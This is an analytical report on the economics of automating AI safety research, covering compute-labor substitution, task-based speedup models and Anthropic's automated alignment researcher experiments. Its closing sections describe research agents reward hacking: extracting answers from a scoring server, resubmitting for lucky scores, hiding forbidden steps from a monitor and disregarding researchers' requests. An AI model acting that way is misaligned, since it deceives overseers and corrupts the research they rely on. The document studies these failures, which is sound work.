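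Forethought's note finds this argument persuasive against a σ as low as 0.7 if the input is raw compute. The argument is less persuasive if the input is frontier experiments. The number of frontier experiments a company can afford has not grown by powers of ten, and may have fallen, because the largest training runs have grown so quickly. Companies would then have to spend more on compute every year to keep running the same number of experiments.

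Forethought still doubts that frontier experiments are the bottleneck. If the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago, progress in AI algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it has. But each company may still use a similar share of its compute for experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size. The apparent lack of a slowdown is therefore better evidence against a severe shortage of full-size runs than against any need for experiments to grow with the models.

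### Newer evidence

Papers from the second half of 2026 have not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

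*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, but this measures how well AI labor replaces human labor. The paper leaves out experiment compute. The value comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, and values of this kind draw on estimates for capital and labor in the wider economy. Tadepalli allows σ to vary from 0 to 0.83. At 0, AI labor is useless without a matching amount of human labor, so the range rules out very little.

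Small experiments may be enough for many algorithmic discoveries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. However, some of the most important innovations have different effects at small and large scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such changes could account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers could therefore still need large runs for some of the most valuable discoveries, in which case no single σ would describe the whole field.

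Experiments could settle more about the elasticity than further study of old spending data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labor as well, which is expensive with human teams but cheaper with AI agents.

The cheapest study that Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could show whether σ is close to zero, since doubling only one input would then achieve almost nothing. They could not distinguish a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 2, because doubling one input gives almost the same result in both cases.

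### What σ might be in safety work

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for safety work. Methods differ widely in how much they depend on experiments and on people, so the best available approach is to assess these dependencies for each method separately.

A training method meant to stop models from deceiving their users may work on a small model but fail on a large one if deception changes as models become more capable. In that case, researchers have to test the method in training runs near the frontier. By contrast, a team that writes tests for an existing model and reads the transcripts mostly needs thinking, because running the tests takes far less compute than training a new model.

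Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a funder buys 100 times as much AI labor, while human hours and experiment compute stay fixed. AI and human labor start with equal weight in thinking. Experiments have a weight of 50% in the frontier training method and 5% in reading and test design, and σ between thinking and experiments is 0.7 for both. Output then rises to these multiples of its starting level:

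| Method | AI replaces people well (σ = 2) | AI replaces people poorly (σ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-scale training | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Reading and test design | 21 | 3.4 |

Even very good AI workers only about triple the training method's output, because they soon run short of experiments. Output from reading and test design can grow much more, but only if AI workers can do what people do. Otherwise, human hours limit both methods.

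A safety funder can buy more experiment compute, an option that the debate over a software intelligence explosion rules out. In the table's most favorable case for frontier-scale training, also increasing experiment compute 100-fold would raise output 51-fold instead of threefold. But Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organizations can pay for even one frontier training run, so experiments will continue to limit this kind of work for most safety funders.

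In reading and test design, the σ between AI and human labor matters more, and the need for human checking can make it very low. If every result needs a fixed amount of an expert's time, σ is effectively zero, and extra AI labor adds nothing once the expert has no time left. If an AI judge or a program can approve most results, AI labor can replace most of the human hours, and σ may be well above 1. Better checking can therefore move a task from the first case to the second, even if the agents doing the work stay the same. How much of a larger job those agents can take over also depends on which of its tasks still need people.

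Methods can also come to depend less on experiments. If researchers found a small-model test that reliably predicted how a training method would work at full size, much of the frontier-scale work would resemble test design. In the example, that could raise the gain from the same purchase of AI labor from threefold to as much as 21-fold. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux for capabilities research. That question matters as much for deciding which safety methods to fund, and AI agents could help answer it by running the same safety experiment on models of many sizes.

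## What happens when only some of the tasks are automated

An elasticity describes how compute and labor trade off across a whole line of work. But an auditor's job contains many tasks, and AI does some well and others hardly at all. Economists analyze such jobs with task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each assigned to a person or a machine. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed much of this approach, and in 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI and economic growth. In these models, the tasks left to people can limit the whole job even when machines do most of it.

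Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the output of a single task as:

X = L + Q/α

Here *L* is the human labor that goes into the task, *Q* is the compute, and α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labor. If nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite and compute adds nothing. As AI improves, α drops to a finite number, but it may still be so large that a person is cheaper. Once α is low enough, a buyer can get more of the task done with compute alone.

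Whether that expands the whole job depends on how the tasks fit together. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if total output can keep growing only if that work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Deciding whether a suspicious transcript shows a real failure is probably a bottleneck, since ten times as many audits would produce roughly ten times as many doubtful cases. Explaining the results to the public is closer to supplementary work, because a company could run ten times as many audits and still publish only a few explanations.

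In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. This result assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The model describes where an economy ends up but does not predict when, so a funder deciding what to buy next year still has to plan around the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

### A 1,000-hour audit

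Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job and does that part β times as fast. If more of one task cannot make up for less of another, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/β)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Cunningham (2026) derives it in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* as the lower bound on the overall gain from speeding up some tasks.

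Suppose an audit would take people 1,000 hours. AI can do the 700 hours spent writing variations of tests, running them and reading the transcripts. The other 300 hours, for threat models, doubtful cases and the final judgment, still need people. If AI works 40 times as fast as people, the 700 hours shrink to 17.5, so the audit takes 317.5 hours and is about 3.1 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the 300 human hours would remain, so the audit could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

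The calculation so far assumes that nobody checks the AI's work. If every ten hours that AI replaces require one hour of human checking, this adds 70 human hours to the audit and brings its total to 387.5 hours, which cuts the speedup to about 2.6. Automatic tests cannot always replace that checking. A March 2026 entry in *Notas de investigación*, METR's list of its shorter studies, reports that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

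Checking matters more as AI takes over more of the job. With the same 40-fold speed, the overall speedups are:

| Share of hours automated | Without checking | One hour of checking per ten hours replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 29 | 7.5 |

At 99% automation, people spend 10 hours on their own tasks and 99 on checking. If the checking rate stays the same, the speedup cannot exceed ten, however capable the AI becomes.

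A funder can also use the formula to choose between faster AI and AI that can do more kinds of work. Raising the AI's speed from 40 to 400 times a person's would increase the speedup without checking from 3.1 to only 3.3. Automating another 100 of the 300 remaining hours, at the original speed, would increase it to 4.5. Those 100 hours might be spent designing new tests. In METR's recent study, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

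Anyone applying the formula needs to measure *s* before the automation. In the example, the automated tasks took 70% of the hours before AI and less than 6% afterwards. Someone who took the later figure from a time log would conclude that AI had sped up the audit by about 6%, when AI had made it three times as fast.

### Why the remaining tasks absorb the budget

Spending shifts toward the work that still takes human hours. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musician-hours to perform as it did when it was written, while factories need far fewer hours to make the same goods. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Through this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, activities whose productivity doesn't grow can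 take a growing share of spending.

At $120 an hour, the 1,000-hour audit costs $120,000 when people do all of it, and the 300 hours that AI cannot do account for 30% of that cost. Suppose AI does the other 700 hours for 3% of the human price, the typical cost ratio in the reanalysis of METR's data. The total falls to about $38,500, and the 300 human hours now account for 93% of it. Making the AI's work free would save only about $2,500 more.

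The price of the remaining work can also rise. If cheap testing leads many companies to order audits at once, they will compete for the few people who can interpret the results. If those people's pay doubled, the audit would cost about $74,500, and the saving from automation would shrink from 68% to 38%. Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck allows for this: work that does not expand must become more valuable as everything around it grows. More trained people and tools that let each expert settle more cases would both help.

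### When one bad step spoils the rest

Amdahl's law accounts for how long each task takes but not how well it is done. The economist Michael Kremer addressed quality in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad step can ruin a product whose other parts are excellent. If a process has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, the whole process has only about a 60% chance.

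Some parts of safety audits have this structure. If the mock software project in a test is broken, the model's 10,000 transcripts may show only how it reacts to broken software, not whether it hides failures, and reading them at lower cost would not fix that.

Because the steps' success rates multiply, the human steps also become more valuable as the automated ones improve. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the automated steps go right, and an 80% chance that a person's judgment at the end is right. Improving that judgment to 90% raises the chance of a sound audit from 40% to 45%. If the automated steps always go right, the same improvement raises it from 80% to 90%, twice the gain. A company that automates most of an audit therefore has more reason to hire very good people for the rest.

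*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of AI automation, uses a similar rule for sequences of steps. An AI completes a sequence with probability α^*d*, where *d* is the sequence's difficulty and α is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Restrepo's α). The chance of success falls exponentially as the sequence gets harder, and a manager has to decide how much the AI should do before someone checks its work.

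In the earlier ten-step process, if a person checks only at the end and the AI starts over after a failure, a good result takes 16.7 steps and 1.7 checks on average. Adding a check after the fifth step catches mistakes earlier, which cuts the average to 12.9 steps but requires 2.6 checks. When compute is expensive, the extra check may save more than it costs. As tokens get cheaper and experts stay scarce, it makes more sense to let agents run longer and throw away more of their work, provided the final check catches mistakes made at any step.

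### When cheap tasks change the work

The 1,000-hour audit example assumes that the company orders the same audit as before, but the company will probably run more tests when testing becomes faster. Cunningham's general formula allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is separate from the σ between compute and labor. For the audit, an elasticity of 0 gives the speedup of 3.1, while 0.5 gives 5.9 and 1 gives 13. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, the speedup would be the full 40, but extra test runs would then have to replace threat models and judgment.

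Changing the mix of work makes AI's effect on productivity, which METR calls uplift, harder to define. METR distinguishes three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI workload with AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more valuable their output has become, allowing for a change in what they do.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer their current workload would take without AI.

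Under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Measuring uplift on the old workload leaves out the benefit of shifting time toward tasks that AI has made faster. Using the new workload exaggerates the benefit, because it includes tasks that people would not have chosen to do when they took longer. METR's example is an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI halves the time each change takes, so the engineer now makes eight. With AI, the old workload would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new workload would take twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes, it rises by 41%.

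The gap is much wider for tests that nobody would have paid people to run. For example, a safety team with 100 hours might, before AI, spend 50 reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each and 50 investigating the doubtful ones. An AI judge then cuts the staff time per transcript to six seconds, so the team covers 10,000 transcripts in about 17 hours and spends the other 83 investigating. Its old workload would now take 50.5 hours instead of 100, so uplift on old tasks is about 2. Without AI, the new workload would take 1,750 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 17.5. It would be arithmetically correct to say that the team now does the work of 17 teams, but the value of its work could have only about doubled.

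Where the gain falls in that range depends on what the extra transcripts contain. If one transcript in a thousand shows a serious failure, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. If the failure appears in one transcript out of ten, the first 300 already contain about 30 examples, and most of the later examples repeat them. Wide automated searches are therefore most useful for finding rare failures, provided the judge can recognize them.

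METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. The comparison is with a luxury car that suddenly costs no more than an ordinary one. In *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), one of the two researchers gives the example of building apps with Claude Code once a single request could produce a working one. The projects would have taken months by hand, but the researcher had hardly built any before, which suggests that they were not worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

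That reasoning needs care when applied to safety tests. At $120 an hour, reading the other 9,700 transcripts by hand would have cost about $194,000. The company refused to pay, so it valued the extra reading at less than that, but the reading could still be worth much more than an AI judge would cost. A company may also undervalue tests that mainly protect other people.

The inequality rests on assumptions that can fail. It assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and have accurate beliefs about how much AI helps on each task. The proof also assumes that doubling everything doubles its value, which is not true of a search that only needs to find one example. METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs or poor incentives could even reverse the inequality.

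### What people report and what researchers can measure

People have been badly wrong before about how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those tools are now old, and METR tried to repeat the trial with newer ones. But METR (2026) judged the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. The people who gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, which would make the measured speedup too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken.

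Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the wording. One would expect this gap if people were using AI for many tasks of modest value. The estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, and METR's own staff, who know the earlier results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Of the seven people who reported the largest gains in value, METR could find public output from only two, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

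Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa used this figure to estimate the effect on research output. The simplest version of the estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI does not speed up anything else. With an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

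The result hardly depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code much more than eight times as fast per hour to produce eight times as much code. The top row shows Baumol's disease within a single job, as tasks other than coding grow from half of a researcher's time to 83%. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same rise. The effects nearly cancel at eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

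The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and calls the uncertainty substantial.

Lines of code are also a poor unit. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa corrects for a figure near the middle of that range and assumes that AI helps less with important code, which lowers the estimate to about 2. Some of the new code may be the software version of a Cadillac task. Kwa has seen METR colleagues build an interactive diagram of a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Overall, Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

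Kwa's calculation also suggests that the audit formula's figure of 3.1 may be too pessimistic for a team free to redesign its audit. If other work took half the time before AI, did not speed up at all and strictly limited research, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise suggests that research tasks can partly replace one another. This inference fails if much of the code is useless. A commenter on Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where AI let a team test more ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

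A research program also speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity rises, because it needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed scales with labor to the power of 0.55. With compute held fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would then speed up the program by a factor of about 1.8.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a METR team later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI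 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also concerns work with clear answers, unlike the hardest parts of an audit.

METR's November 2026 pilot, which compared two Claude models on the same training script, avoids several of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants a model and counted only the hours of active human work. Everyone worked with AI and could not drift toward easier or less useful tasks. Participants worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. But because the task was fixed, the pilot cannot show what people would have done with the time they saved. It also measures the gain from one model to the next, which is smaller than the gain over no AI if the older model already helped. If a safety researcher spends 20% of the week on similar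 tasks and their other work does not speed up, the formula gives about 10% more output for a 1.8-fold speedup.

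## Alignment experiments run by AI agents

Much alignment research is trial and error, like METR's training-script task. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did such work on their own, from the first idea to the analysis. The company calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). For both studies, the human researchers picked outcome-gradable problems, meaning that software can score each result.

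### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of the corrections people give would then contain mistakes the systems could have avoided. Researchers simulate this by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one, and they look for training methods that let the student outperform its teacher.

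Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher labeled the training examples, making mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

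PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25, while a student no better than its teacher scores 0.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem. Each had a separate computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for one another to reuse. The correct test labels stayed on a remote server, which accepted an agent's predictions and returned a PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days and 800 hours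 of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the winning ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours, if the researchers kept eight-hour days. Tests on new data are better evidence than these scores, because the agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some of their apparent progress may have been luck, like the NanoGPT gains that disappeared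 when METR reran them.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to math problems and to programming problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on programming, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on programming.

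They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, in the system Anthropic uses to train its products. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so it was apparently not the one that reached 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective. The team suspects that it read out the model's preferences too crudely. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods, but the April study has not yet demonstrated a benefit to a model that people use.

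The agents did better when each started with a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one was advised to use tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another to give some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, without these suggestions, soon converged on a few similar ideas and finished well below 0.97, though still at almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions made performance worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, while agents left alone tended to run a small test of an idea first.

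### Repairing ten known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one open problem to ten kinds of misbehavior that benchmarks can already measure (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel until they stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. Other agents surveyed the literature for them beforehand.

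In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the target model on answers written by a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small target model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

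The score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed, where the gap runs from the untrained model's result to a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean. This penalizes lopsided methods. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. The best methods closed between 26% and 96%:

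| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
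| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

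For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one additional benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. The improvements also held when Chen and colleagues applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced misbehavior in nearly all the comparisons that used Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages conversations to draw out another's bad behavior.

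These results depended on scoring several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, showed much the same pattern.

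The check for side effects was loose. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, grade-school math and instruction-following, and threw out methods that clearly made it worse. But the test sets were so small that a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company might well reject a fix that caused a drop that large. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues dropped "Reliably" from the title and changed the abstract to describe general capability as "largely" preserved.

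### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

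The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score and had no chance to revise, so the comparison is between their first drafts and the best of about 150 agent attempts per failure. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which may mean only that the ideas needed a second try. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the statistic used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one, according to Anthropic.

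Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat it as a direct contest.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that each started from one researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. The team explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the team did no better in the end.

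This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, while the jailbreak test had seven, so chance could account for more of the April difference. The August agents also began with a survey of the literature, which may have given them enough directions. So at least on problems with good benchmarks, a shortage of people with ideas no longer seems to limit the work.

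### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The April methods had failed to improve a production model, so the August team tried a harder version of that test. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to improve, before that model had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. Petri scored all ten failures together, and the team rejected any solution that made the Opus model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.

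Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

That ratio is not a like-for-like comparison, because Anthropic's full training serves many purposes besides these ten, while Sonnet 5 worked directly on the audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through the long training on other tasks that a commercial model receives. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can improve a frontier model's audit scores in days, which the April study could not show. Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, though they can rerun the small-model ones with the published code.

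### What the experiments cost

Anthropic's hourly rate of $22 in April includes the cost of training models during the experiments. Its $4 rate in August covers only the agent's inference, not the compute used to test its ideas, so the drop does not mean that agents became five times cheaper.

Total costs give a fairer comparison with people. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate and with eight-hour days, the two researchers in April would have cost about $17,000:

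| Work | Hours | Hourly rate | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, nine agents | 800 | $22 | $18,000 | Tokens and model training |
| April, two researchers | 112 | $150 | $16,800 | Labor |
| August, five agents on one failure | up to 240 | $4 | up to $960 | Tokens |
| August, one human idea | up to 8 | $150 | up to $1,200 | Labor |

In April, an agent's hour cost 15% as much as a person's, but the agents' total bill was slightly higher than the researchers' would have been. The researchers also trained models, so their true cost was above $16,800. The agents achieved a much better score in somewhat less time.

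The agents' advantage is clearer in the August figures. They tried about 160 methods per failure, each using half an hour of chip time. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, training adds about $240, bringing the total to about $1,200 before scoring. A single eight-hour human proposal cost about the same, without implementation.

Chips account for a larger share of the cost when the models are larger. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each search lasted a week and used 12 agents with eight chips each, for a total of 16,128 chip-hours, or about $40,000 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. At the August rate, the agents' tokens would have cost only about $8,000, so cheaper AI labor saves little on experiments like these.

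None of these totals includes building the environment. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tasks hard to cheat on. Chen and colleagues checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. At two minutes each, checking five benchmarks for one failure takes a little over eight hours and costs about $1,250. This step alone may cost more than the agents' entire search, even without counting the time spent finding the benchmarks and reading the rejected ones. A team can spread the expense over many searches, as Chen and colleagues did, but benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and people have to prepare harder ones.

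### How the agents cheated

Agents in both studies sometimes engaged in reward hacking, raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. In April some of them exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept runs that scored well by luck, or extracted correct answers from the scoring server. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

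The August environment was harder to cheat in, partly because the agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. After the runs, AI monitors read the transcripts of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 methods (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was a method that the study reported.

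The true number could be higher, because AI monitors miss a good deal of cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to find the exact commands that cheated in 169 transcripts of research agents at work. In 41 of the transcripts, the agent really had cheated. The other 128 recorded honest work into which the researchers had inserted cheating commands. The typical transcript had 264 commands, only one of which cheated. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Chen and colleagues' monitor may have done better, because it had the easier task of judging whether a transcript contained any cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

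### Arcadia Impact's runs

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has studied its own automated research in a similar setup. Four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours, submit a couple of hundred results, and see their scores on a leaderboard. At some point during a run, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what it is trying to do. A judge model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and its actual behavior match what the researchers wanted.

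In the first of three case studies, the agents looked for ways to teach a model invented concepts, and their scores rose steadily. The check-ins showed problems, although the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, another was optimizing directly against the test that was supposed to be off-limits, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to benefit from noise in the scoring.

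The second run turned out best, even though its score was broken. The agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular cue, that later training would not remove. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that withstood random retraining. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. The team's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could not raise their score any further.

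In the third, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread through the AI safety community. AI judges scored the drafts. The agents noticed that the judges were inconsistent and kept resubmitting the same text until it scored well, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers then asked for better research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score. One agent that restarted with an empty memory began collecting real data, but went back to trying to raise its score after it lost first place. The team concedes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behavior.

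Three runs are too few to show how common such behavior is, and an agent can lie in a check-in. But the runs do show that a person who looks only at the scores can overrate or underrate a run. The researcher on the third task had dismissed the repeat run entirely, although the check-ins revealed periods of useful work in it. The agents' own accounts get harder to read as a run goes on, because the agents increasingly write in private shorthand. Chen and colleagues may have avoided some of this because their agents began every round in a fresh session and had to write up each method clearly, but nobody has tested whether those measures helped.

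### Does compute now buy alignment progress?

Wen and colleagues describe their system as one that "turns compute into alignment progress". A task becomes work that compute can buy only if agents do it well enough, each accepted result costs less than one from a person, and output keeps rising with spending while human hours barely grow.

AI agents now seem good enough at repairing well-measured failures in small models. For production models, the only evidence is one method that had no effect and one promising audit score.

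The August searches probably cost less than human work of the same quality, even with several hours of checking included. The comparison for April depends on what counts as an accepted result. If a high PGR is enough, the $18,000 achieved far more than the same money spent on researchers, but it has not yet produced an improvement to a production model.

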